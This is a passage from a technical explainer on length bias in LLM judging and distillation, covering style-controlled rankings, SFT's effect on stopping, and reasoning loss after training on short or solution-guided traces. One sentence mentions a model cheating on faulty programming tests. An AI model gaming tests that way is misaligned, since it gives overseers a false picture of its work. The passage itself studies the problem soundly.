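Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $Z_k$ is the difference between the answers on feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on the votes. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the instruction difficulty in AlpacaEval's formula.) The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The new ranking uses only the strengths.

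The researchers measure length differently from Dubois and colleagues. They divide the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths, then normalise the result. An answer of 40 tokens therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly the same length.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Controlling for all four features left the top model in first place but moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th.

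Arena's voters also favoured long answers, yet removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, with a correlation of 0.98. The judge's preference for length probably either was stronger than the voters' or benefited different models.

Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, so it assumes that length has the same effect for each of them. AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate coefficient for each model, which is more flexible but needs more data per model. Style control also assumes that the effect is similar across the kinds of question in the ranking. In August 2025 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search ranking would default to the calculation without style control, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

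The approach has spread to other features. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on human votes that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for loading time is easier to justify than controlling for length, because waiting longer doesn't change what an answer contains.

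### Stating a length limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, takes a different approach and puts a word limit in the prompt. The paper argues that many prompts leave the desired length undefined. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences if the user is listening to a voice assistant, or several pages if the user is reading on a laptop.

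For each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge that isn't given the limit compares the answer with the baseline in the usual way. The table shows the results for four of the models, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate of answers within the limit |
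|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |

Llama had the highest win rate of the four because it usually obeyed the limit, but it did worst among answers within the limit. The last column is only a rough guide, since each model broke the limit on different prompts, but it suggests that the overall win rate measures obedience to the limit at least as much as the quality of the answers. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may obey limits better.

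The method assumes that the limit reflects what a user wants. It also leaves some length bias in the comparison. The baseline's answer is exactly as long as the limit allows, so an answer that obeys the limit can't be longer, and a judge that favours length will favour the baseline.

Still, when the prompt states a length limit, the models actually write answers of the required length, which no correction can make them do. The regression estimates how a longer answer from the student would fare, whereas a new prompt can show what the student writes when it has more room. But because the models wrote these answers under a stated limit, the result doesn't describe the answers users get when they state no limit.

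### When length carries content

The main objection to length correction is that longer answers are sometimes better because of what the extra words contain, so removing the effect of length also removes part of the difference in quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias from reward models, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. It notes that people often rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for long answers.

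The regression doesn't use the text of the answers, so it can't detect what a student left out. If two students' answers had the same lengths and the same verdicts on every prompt, both students would get the same corrected win rate, even if one left out polite closing offers and the other left out warnings like the one in the router example.

In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the researchers added length as a variable. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the first figure included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient can likewise include some of the effect of useful content, which no variable in the regression measures. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to its style features,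 and its *sentiment control* includes a similar warning that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

There are two good replies to this objection. The first is that the length-controlled win rate only compares the models as if their answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that the evaluator wants this comparison. On this view, the score doesn't imply that extra content is worthless. A model that fits more useful information into the same number of words still gets credit through the model term.

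The other is that the raw win rate is too easy to manipulate. If asking for more detail can raise a model's score from 50.0% to 64.3%, developers will have a reason to make their models wordier, and the ranking will become less informative. An imperfect correction may be better than none. *Following Length Constraints* cautions that it isn't clear whether models can also exploit the corrected score, and the truncation experiment shows that a determined developer can, to some extent.

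These replies are convincing for a public ranking of many models, where verbosity varies widely and developers have an incentive to exploit it. They are weaker for comparing a student with its own baseline. The team isn't trying to game its own test, and it has reason to fear that training on short answers removed something useful. The correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't help much, because a method can rank 38 very different models well and still be several points off when comparing two similar ones.

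How misleading the correction is depends on why the student's win rate is 44%. If the judge simply prefers longer answers, the corrected figure is the better one. If the student leaves out useful content it could supply on request, the corrected figure may be a fair estimate of its ability but will overstate the quality of the answers users receive. If the student has become less capable, the model term should capture most of the loss, unless the student's errors are concentrated in its short answers.

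The team can roughly estimate how much of the length coefficient reflects a preference for length itself by comparing it with the judge's results on expansion pairs, where the extra words add nothing. In the invented example, the length term alone would lower the shorter answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 35%. With the invented judge whose signed score was +0.22, the shorter answer had a win rate of 39% in expansion pairs. If the length gaps are similar, empty words explain about 11 of the 15 percentage points. The other 4 probably come from content or errors that vary with length, and setting the length term to zero would remove those 4 points too.

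## How a student picks up its teacher's answer length

A length correction is applied to answers the student has already written. To see what it might hide, a team needs to know why the student began to write shorter answers, which depends on what training on the teacher's text changes in the student.

### Learning when to stop

A language model writes one token at a time, and the software stops generating when the model produces an end-of-answer token. The length of an answer therefore depends on when the model produces that token. In SFT, every training answer ends with it, and the student learns to predict it in the same way as any other token. A 250-token answer from the teacher, including the end-of-answer token, gives the student 249 examples of continuing and one of stopping.

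The SFT loss contains no term for length, and adding a penalty on the number of tokens would not affect training. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) explains that a slight change to the model's weights leaves that number unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is zero. To make small clinical models more concise, the paper instead raises the probability of the end token at every position beyond a chosen length.

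The student also learns what to write before it stops. Suppose the teacher's answers about resetting a router end right after the last step, where the baseline would often have added another sentence, such as a warning about the password or an offer of further help. Training makes the end token more probable at that point and every token that could begin another sentence less probable, so the student becomes less likely to add either the warning or the offer. The student can also learn brevity from earlier parts of the answer, for instance when the teacher lists three possible faults and the baseline would have listed five.

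At each position, SFT treats the teacher's token as the only right one. A teacher might stop at a given point in 60% of its attempts and continue in the other 40%, but a single training answer shows only one of these outcomes. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) connects this strict treatment with its finding that standard SFT is especially sensitive to the surface style of the training text. In the paper's experiments, response length did not consistently predict accuracy.

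### A stopping chance of 1 in 400

A simplified calculation shows how small a change is enough. Suppose that a model stops with the same probability $p$ at every token. The probability that its answer is exactly $n$ tokens long is

$$P(n) = (1-p)^{n-1}\,p$$

and the average length is $1/p$. A stopping chance of 1 in 400 gives answers of 400 tokens on average, and a chance of 1 in 200 gives answers of 200. In percentages, the chance rises from 0.25% to 0.50%. A change of a quarter of a percentage point halves the answer, because the model faces the choice hundreds of times.

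If the training data contain $N$ answers with $T$ tokens in total, they include $N$ stops and $T - N$ continuations, so under the same model the SFT loss is lowest at $p = N/T$. This is one divided by the teacher's average length, so a student that had only $p$ to learn would match that average exactly. In the invented case, the baseline's 400 tokens correspond to a stopping chance of 0.25%, the teacher's 250 to 0.40% and the student's 300 to 0.33%, so the student has moved only part of the way from the baseline to the teacher.

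A real model's chance of stopping varies greatly over the course of an answer. It almost never stops in mid-sentence, and its chance of stopping jumps once the answer is complete. If the chance were a constant 1 in 400 at every token, about 5% of answers would end within 20 tokens, often in mid-sentence, and about 8% would run past 1,000. Any unfinished answer would also have another 400 tokens to go on average, even if it were already 300 tokens long. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict the remaining length at every token and uses the predictions to make answers longer or shorter, which could not work if the text so far held no information about the remaining length.

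The calculation also leaves out the prompt, even though the same student may answer a question about a capital city in one word and write several pages when asked for an essay. Because the calculation treats all tokens before the last one alike, it can't show which content disappeared.

### When the end token fails

In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that the end token controls length, though in on-policy distillation and in the opposite direction. They trained a small Qwen3 base model, which had had no chat training, with a larger, fully trained Qwen3 model as its teacher. The two models share a vocabulary but use different end tokens. Whenever the student stopped, the teacher gave the student's end token a low probability, so the token received a negative score and training made it less likely. The student gave the teacher's end token a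 probability of about $10^{-11}$, so it almost never sampled that token and had little chance to learn to use it instead.

The probability of the student's own end token, at the points where its answers ended, fell from about 0.8 early in training to nearly zero. Its answers grew until many reached the limit of 7,168 tokens. The student had often found the correct answer early and then repeated itself.

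Setting the software to accept either end token made no difference, because the scores stayed the same. When Yang and colleagues changed the scoring to count both tokens as stopping, the student's answers returned to nearly the teacher's length. The same change helped with Llama and Gemma models, although the Llama student's answers were still noticeably longer than its teacher's. Since the runs differed only in how they treated end tokens, this is strong evidence that the stopping probability controls length.

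The end-token mismatch is not the only influence on answer length, since in another model family answers grew again late in training even with the corrected scoring. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) lists other possible causes of such growth, including teachers that favour continuing after the answer has been given. Yang and colleagues tested only mathematics problems. In SFT, the mismatch they describe should not arise if the training answers finish with the end token that the software recognises.

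### How far the student moves

In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured how far a student moves toward its teacher's answer length, using SFT on 500 prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They left out prompts that allow only one natural length, such as a request for a haiku. They wrote six groups of short prefixes, ranging from "Respond briefly:" to "Leave no stone unturned", with four wordings in each group, and also used prompts with no prefix.

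Each experiment used one prefix to set the length of the training answers, another before the prompts during training, and a third before the test prompts. The researchers could therefore train GPT-4.1 on the same short answers while asking for brief answers, detailed answers or no particular length.

The result was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Written as a formula, it is roughly

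$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} \approx \left(\frac{L_{\text{data}}}{L_{\text{prompt}}}\right)^{0.5}$$

where $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the lengths of the model's answers before and after training, $L_{\text{data}}$ is the average length of the training answers, and $L_{\text{prompt}}$ is the length that the training prompt elicited from the model before training. If the training answers are four times shorter than the training prompt would normally elicit, the trained model's answers become about half as long.

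The fitted exponent was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 or 0.43 for the other four models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B). With these exponents, if the training answers are a quarter as long as they should be, the new answers are 52% to 56% as long as the old ones. The exponents are impressively close for models of such different sizes, but each point on the line is an average over all the test prefixes, which hides a good deal of variation.

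The line flattened for requests for very short answers, because those answers had little room to get shorter. It also flattened for requests for very long answers. The effect was strongest when the test prefix matched the training prefix and weaker when the two were far apart.

For the invented student, closing half the gap on a logarithmic scale would give $\sqrt{400 \times 250} \approx 316$ tokens, slightly more than its 300. A real student could easily move further, because ordinary distillation uses similar prompts in training and testing, the condition where the effect was strongest, and usually far more than 500 examples. The half-gap rule is probably a rough lower estimate of how much a student will change.

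### The same answers under a different prompt

The formula compares the training answers with what the training prompt would normally elicit, so the same answers can make the student write more or less, depending on the prompt. Suppose the training answers average 100 tokens (the numbers here are invented). If they are paired with prompts for detailed answers, which would normally elicit 400 tokens, the student learns to write less, and its answers to other prompts become about half as long. With prompts for brief answers, which would normally elicit 50 tokens, the student learns to write more, and its answers to other prompts grow by about 40%.

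In Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh's experiments, training GPT-4.1 on fairly short answers made it write more under most test prefixes if the training prefix asked for even shorter answers, and less if it asked for long ones. The effect was weaker with long training answers. This happens because SFT fits the model's behaviour under the training prompt to the data, and part of that change carries over to other prompts. If the training prompt already elicits answers about as long as those in the data, SFT changes their length little.

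When a team asks its teacher to be concise and keeps that request in the student's training prompts, the student can learn to associate short answers with the request. If the team deletes the request before training, the student learns to give short answers to ordinary questions.

This rule may hold unusually well for length. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to programming problems to discourage it from cheating on faulty tests. In that experiment, the wording of the training prompt made almost no difference to the result.

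### Losing the ability to follow length requests

A mismatch between prompt and data can shift a model's average answer length, and it can also change how the model responds to requests about length. A model that repeatedly sees short answers after requests for exhaustive ones may learn to ignore such requests. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured this by dividing the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's answer lengths across the test prefixes by their mean. The ratio is high if the model writes much more when asked for detail than when asked to be brief, and it would be zero if the request had no effect. Before training, it was 0.81.

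| Request in the training prompts | Spread after fairly short training answers | Spread after long training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Fairly short | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Fairly long | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Long | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| No request | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The model still followed length requests about as well as before when the request used in training matched the length of the training answers. When the request and the answers disagreed most, the spread fell to 0.29 with short answers and 0.37 with long ones. Training with no length request preserved more of the model's ability to follow such requests than training with prefixes that changed the average length by a similar amount.

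This loss of range also limited how far training could push the model in one direction. Models trained on short answers gave their shortest answers when the test prompt also asked for brevity. Those answers were 20.1% shorter than the original model's after training without a prefix, and 19.0% shorter after training with a mismatched prefix. The mismatched prefixes could shift the average more, but they also weakened the model's response to the request. Llama and Qwen3 lost more of their range than the OpenAI models did. The researchers suspect that they chose poor training settings for those two, but they had no time to check.

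The 0.89 is reassuring for a team whose teacher writes short answers. A student trained on short answers to ordinary prompts may write less by default and still give a longer answer when a user asks for one. But real prompt collections include requests such as "explain in detail", and a teacher that answers those briefly too would create the kind of mismatch that did the most damage.

The resulting student could be hard to diagnose. If it has retained the router warning but now gives the same short answer even when asked for a fuller one, the team may conclude that it has lost the warning.

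### Student lengths by distillation method

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer lengths that different training methods produce from the same teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The students were two small Qwen2.5 models that had already been through chat training. GPT-5-Chat returns only text, so on-policy training needs a substitute for its token probabilities. One method, GAD, trains a critic model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student when the critic scores its answer highly. The researchers' own method, GRGC, adds steps that keep the critic's scores for the student's different answers to one prompt clearly apart. Both methods begin with a round of SFT.

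The table shows average answer lengths in tokens on a held-out set of 479 chat prompts.

| | 3B student | 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 329.1 | 329.1 |
| Student before distillation | 338.9 | 317.8 |
| After SFT on fixed teacher answers | 318.2 | 310.4 |
| After GAD | 438.0 | 396.1 |
| After GRGC | 328.1 | 335.7 |

SFT produced the shortest answers for both students. GAD increased the 3B student's length by 29% and the 1.5B student's by 25%, while GRGC kept both within about 2% of the teacher's length. Cui and colleagues attribute the short SFT answers to training on a fixed set of teacher texts, which leaves the student little chance to explore, but they didn't test this explanation.

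The teacher's answers were about as long as the students' own, so these results are weak evidence about a teacher that writes much less. They do show that SFT doesn't simply copy the teacher's average length. The 1.5B student's answers became 2% shorter, although its teacher wrote 4% more than it did. One possible reason is that the students chose the most probable token at every step when answering the test prompts. A student that matched the teacher's average when sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities could still write less under this rule. The results have no margins of error, so a difference of seven tokens may also be noise.

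Longer answers did not reliably score better. A Qwen2.5-72B judge scored each student's answer against a reference answer. The 1.5B student trained with SFT outscored the reference on 18.8% of prompts. The one trained with GAD wrote answers 86 tokens longer but outscored the reference on 15.7%. The one trained with GRGC wrote answers of intermediate length and outscored the reference on 26.1%.

A stable length doesn't guarantee stable ability either. After SFT, the same small student's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 46.4% to 39.8%, though its average chat answer was only seven tokens shorter.

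The difference between methods is clearer when the length gap is larger. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), all four students wrote progressively less when trained with SFT on a commercial teacher's 247-token answers, while the on-policy methods kept lengths fairly stable. But on-policy training can also shorten answers. In the LMSYS experiment described earlier, a teacher trained to be brief scored the student's tokens, and the student's responses shrank by about two-thirds. A teacher that scores tokens passes on its own stopping probabilities, whereas a critic or marking scheme that scores whole answers passes on the teacher's brevity only if brief answers earn higher scores.

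### Training on the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite case, training on longer answers, in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They took the 52,000 Alpaca examples, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model, and kept only the 1,000 with the longest answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on this selection and compared it with versions trained on the full Alpaca data, on the 1,000 Alpaca answers that GPT-3.5 rated highest (AlpaGasus), and on LIMA, 1,000 examples that people had selected or written.

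| Training set | Average training answer (tokens) | Average answer after training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 51.4 | 86.1 |
| AlpaGasus, 1,000 highest rated | 63.7 | 99.7 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 256.8 | 225.1 |
| LIMA, 1,000 | 531.3 | 212.2 |

The longest Alpaca answers were five times as long as the average one, and the model trained on them wrote 2.6 times as much as the model trained on the full set. Output length therefore grew roughly as training answer length to the power 0.6, which is close to the half-gap rule, although the two training sets also differed in size and prompts. LIMA doesn't fit this pattern. Its answers were twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, but the model trained on them wrote slightly less. Many of LIMA's prompts came from community forums and may call for long replies. If so, training on them would do less to lengthen the model's replies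 to other prompts.

GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the full-data model in 72.4% of comparisons and ranked it lower in 15.2%. Against the LIMA model, the figures were 46.3% and 28.3%. Zhao and colleagues argued that length alone did not explain these results. The LIMA comparison supports this well because the two models wrote almost equally long answers. In a separate study, people told to ignore length preferred the longest-answer model to the full-data model, with a win rate of 71.0% over 425 judgments. This evidence is weaker because the instruction may work no better on people than on LLM judges.

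The researchers also tried to equalise the lengths directly, first by blocking the end token until an answer had reached 150 tokens. This brought the full-data model to 199 tokens, against 202 for the longest-answer model. The longest-answer model still won 66.3% of comparisons and lost 17.4%. But this test is unfair to the full-data model, which normally finished after about 86 tokens and was now forced to keep writing after its answer was complete.

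A second test, with models based on Mistral-7B, used prompts to change the lengths, which is more natural. When the researchers asked the full-data model for a set number of paragraphs, its answers grew to 197 tokens, slightly more than the longest-answer model's 184. The longest-answer model's win rate against it, counting ties as half a win, fell from about 85% at their ordinary lengths to 67%. Its win rate against the AlpaGasus model fell from 76% to 57% when prompts brought the two models' answers to 158 and 143 tokens.

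Matching the lengths removed about half of the advantage in one comparison and three-quarters in the other. The remaining win rates suggest that the long training answers taught something besides length. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence conclusive that the judges' length bias does not account for the results, but the experiment can't show how much of the lost advantage was bias. Some of the loss may reflect awkward answers to the added instructions, and some may reflect useful content in the longer answers.

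## What a student loses when the teacher's text leaves out reasoning

Short training answers can also remove abilities the student already had. The risk is greatest for students that write a reasoning trace, because they do much of their problem-solving there. Four studies from 2026 examined such losses, mostly on mathematics problems. The researchers checked final answers with a program, so a judge's length bias can't explain the results.

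### A teacher that hides its reasoning

Many commercial models return a final response and hide their reasoning. In *Bridged Self-Distillation*, Chen and colleagues trained four small Qwen3 models on text from one such teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, and on text from two open models that show their full reasoning. Each student trained on 2,400 mathematics problems per teacher. Luna's texts averaged 247 tokens, while the open teachers' averaged about 4,000. Luna was also the best of the three at mathematics, scoring 87.2% on the test problems against about 69% for each of the others.

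The table shows the students' average scores on three competitions of 30 problems each, with four attempts per problem. The last column is for the researchers' own method, which the next subsection explains.

| Student | Before training | SFT, Qwen3-32B (long) | SFT, Nemotron (long) | SFT, Luna (short) | Bridged method, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
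| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.4 | 40.8 | 38.1 | 39.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 12.5 |

SFT on Luna's short text lowered the scores of three of the four students, and the smallest lost about three-quarters of its score. But SFT on long traces also lowered the score in five of eight cases. For the three larger students, the average change was −1.9 points with Luna's text, −2.7 with Qwen3-32B's and −0.1 with Nemotron's. Only the smallest student did clearly worse with the short text. Many of the other differences may be noise, since a score near 50% on 360 attempts has a margin of error of at least 5 points.

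The table understates the damage because it reports the best saved version of each student. Chen and colleagues saved a version every 25 updates and used a separate set of problems to choose one. For all four students trained on Luna's text, they chose the first version, saved after a sixth of the training. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score had fallen to nearly zero.

The harm also spread beyond mathematics. On 200 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B scored 63.5% before training. With Luna's text, it scored 62.1% after 25 updates and 54.1% after 150, while its average response shrank from 3,031 tokens to 1,059. A student can also lose accuracy while writing more. With Nemotron's long traces, the same model's average response grew to 3,600 tokens and its score fell to 60.8%. Chance would not easily explain either loss.

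Luna's text differed from the open teachers' text in content as well as length. Luna's reasoning was hidden, and its response was a finished write-up that left out the failed attempts and revisions. Chen and colleagues put the working from that write-up in the part of the training text reserved for reasoning. As a result, students that had used that part to explore and check their work learned to write a short, tidy solution there instead. Because the length, the content and the teacher all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm.

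### Using the teacher's text without copying it

Chen and colleagues' own method instead uses the same short solution from the teacher as privileged context, meaning information available during training but not when the student answers. The student first solves the problem without seeing the solution, and a program checks its final answer. If the answer is correct, training makes the student's tokens more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the answer is wrong, training makes them less likely, and the teacher's solution helps determine which tokens get the largest penalty.

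To set these penalties, a frozen copy of the student reads the problem together with the teacher's solution. It writes nothing, but calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. The method compares the two probabilities:

$$\delta_t = \log q_t - \log p_t, \qquad w_t = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(e^{-\delta_t}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the student's probability for the token, $q_t$ is the copy's probability, and $w_t$ multiplies the penalty. If the copy given the solution assigns the token a lower probability than the student does, $\delta_t$ is negative and the penalty grows. In one example, the student wrote $1/5^{m+1}$ for the length of an interval when the correct length was $4/5^{m+1}$. A copy given a full solution assigned the wrong numerator a much lower probability than the student had. A copy given only the problem's final answer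 assigned it almost the same probability as the student had, because the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong.

The teacher's influence is small by design. The clip function keeps its input between 0.8 and 1.2, and $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero during training. Each weight is therefore between 0.9 and 1.1 even at the start, and most of the training signal comes from the program that checks the answers.

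With Luna's text, this method raised all four students' scores. So the short text contained useful information, and the harm came from training students to reproduce it. The comparison with SFT isn't entirely fair because the bridged method, unlike SFT, also rewards correct answers. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B and a long-trace teacher, rewards alone raised the score from 59.2 to 60.6. Adding a three-sentence hint as context raised it to 61.7, an outline of up to eight steps to 62.5, and the full trace to 63.9. Fuller reasoning seems to be more useful, but the gaps between neighbouring results are too small to be sure.

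The method needs a program that tells right answers from wrong ones, so it wouldn't work for open-ended questions such as the one about the router. Checking answers also appears to protect the student's score. Chen and colleagues tried an existing method that has no answer check and trains the student to match the solution-reading copy on every response. Between updates 25 and 150, the student's responses shrank from about 16,800 tokens to 12,500, and its score fell from 63.3 to 55.8.

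### The same model with the solution in view

A copy of the model that has already read the solution has little need to search for one, and this changes how it writes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the change by counting ten uncertainty markers, words that express doubt during reasoning: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". To test the list, they had GPT-5 extract more than 99,000 expressions of doubt from 9,600 reasoning traces by eight models. The ten words accounted for 75–93% of the most common expressions, depending on the model family.

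They then gave 100 difficult problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with different amounts of help. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| What the model saw | Correct | Average tokens | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Also a solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
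| Also a solution rewritten by the model | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Also a full solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model saw the full solution, its responses were one-seventh as long and contained about one-twentieth as many markers of doubt, so these markers became less frequent relative to the rest of the text. Seeing only the write-up had much less effect. The model still wrote about 12,000 tokens, presumably because it had to work out much of the reasoning itself.

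For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues used this model to write two training sets of 800 correct responses each. Responses averaged about 12,000 tokens in the set it wrote unaided and about 2,000 in the set it wrote with full solutions in view. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on each set.

| Benchmark | Before training | After long traces | After short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
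| AIME24 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME25 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC23 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Training on long traces left the model's performance about the same, while training on short ones cut its AIME24 score by more than half. Every training response was correct and came from the same model, so neither mistakes in the text nor an outside teacher's unfamiliar style can explain the difference. The loss on MATH500 is especially surprising because those problems are much easier and the model had solved almost all of them before training.

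One training problem is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a nine-by-nine board, all on squares of one colour, so that none attacks another. Without help, the model considers a counting formula that might get complicated, tries to recast the problem as a graph, and eventually finds that the white squares fall into two separate groups. With the solution in view, it reaches this observation with hardly any detours. Both responses give the answer 40,320. A student trained on the shorter, guided response sees the key observation but not how to find one.

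### Students that write their own answers

A similar loss can occur even when the student copies no text. Kim and colleagues also trained models on their own answers, while a copy of each model that could read the solution acted as the teacher and scored each token. This training cut AIME24 scores, relative to their starting values, by 40.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B. The losses were smaller when the copy saw the solution without its reasoning trace.

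The researchers measured where the student and the copy disagreed. On uncertainty markers, their predictions differed 1.9 to 6.8 times as much as on the average token, and "Hmm" showed the largest difference. A model with the solution in its context is unlikely to write "Hmm", so it gives the word a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to write it too. The student then learns to write as confidently as a model that has seen the solution, without having seen it.

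Kim and colleagues give an example from AIME24 that asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, also read as numbers, add up to 99. A student trained with ordinary reinforcement learning kept checking its conditions and found the correct count of 45. The student trained by the solution-reading copy correctly worked out that the digits in the top row must add up to 8 and that each column's two digits must add up to 9. But it left the top-row condition out of its final count and answered 1,000. Checking that count against the conditions it had worked out would have exposed the error.

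### Penalising the markers

These results show that markers and accuracy fall together, but the missing markers might be only a side effect. To test whether suppressing them causes harm, Kim and colleagues penalised them directly during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no solution in view. In this kind of training, each token receives an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if the whole answer did better than the student's other attempts at the problem. The researchers changed it to

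$$\tilde{A}_t = \begin{cases} \min(A_t,\,-0.5) & \text{if the token is an uncertainty marker} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training therefore made the markers less likely even when they appeared in correct answers. The student's responses became shorter and its scores fell, though less than with the solution-reading copy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the word list may have missed some ways of expressing doubt, which the student could keep using.

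This is fairly good evidence that suppressing doubt harms reasoning, because the researchers changed only the penalty. But the responses also became shorter, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of suppressing doubt from the effect of shortening responses. The penalty may also have done harm by penalising words that are common in correct answers. A second run that penalised equally common neutral words would have tested this.

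Another experiment suggests that uncertainty markers such as "wait" matter less than the reasoning that goes with them. A model that already knows the answer can write them without having anything to reconsider. Kim and colleagues told the solution-reading model to solve each problem from scratch in full detail and to include as much uncertainty as possible. Its responses grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, with 31.4 markers each, or about 10 per 1,000 tokens, not far from the 14 in unaided responses. Yet when they used this prompt for the teacher in on-policy training, the student still lost much of its accuracy on AIME24.

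Learning from the solution-reading copy also made the student surer of each next step, as well as less likely to express doubt. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of the student's predictions, which is high when many next tokens seem plausible. Entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 with this teacher, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 0.401. The student's added confidence was often misplaced on unfamiliar problems.

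### Why shorter was better in chemistry

The same kind of training worked well on a set of chemistry questions, where learning from a copy of itself that could read the solution made a student's responses much shorter and quickly made them more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the variety of problems the student has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same types. The mathematics training set has about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use different ones. A student that repeatedly practices the same six tasks can learn a direct way to solve each one, so it has less need to search.

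To test this explanation, the researchers varied the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, the student quickly reached high scores on its training problems while its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to lower even those scores. On new problems, performance suffered most after training on the fewest problems, because the student had learned short methods that didn't work on other problems.

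The explanation is plausible, but the researchers tested it only in mathematics. The chemistry questions may also differ in other ways. For example, calculating a molecular weight requires a known procedure and little search, no matter how many other tasks the student has to learn. Testing the student on new types of chemistry question would show whether the shorter responses also did harm there that the original questions didn't reveal.

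The effect on accuracy also seems to depend on how hard the problems are. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B learned from the solution-reading copy to write about half as much on AMC23, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. On the harder AIME24, its accuracy fell from 25% to 23%. A team that tests only easy problems could conclude that writing less doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Training on traces without doubt

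Solution-guided traces lack doubt because the model has already been shown the solution. In a companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the doubt without showing the model a solution. They told each of five models to proceed directly, without expressing uncertainty, and collected 800 traces that still reached the correct answer. They then trained each model on its own doubt-free traces and tested it on AIME24. The test has only 30 problems, so the table also gives the number solved, calculated from the percentages.

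| Model | Before training | After training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4 → 2 |
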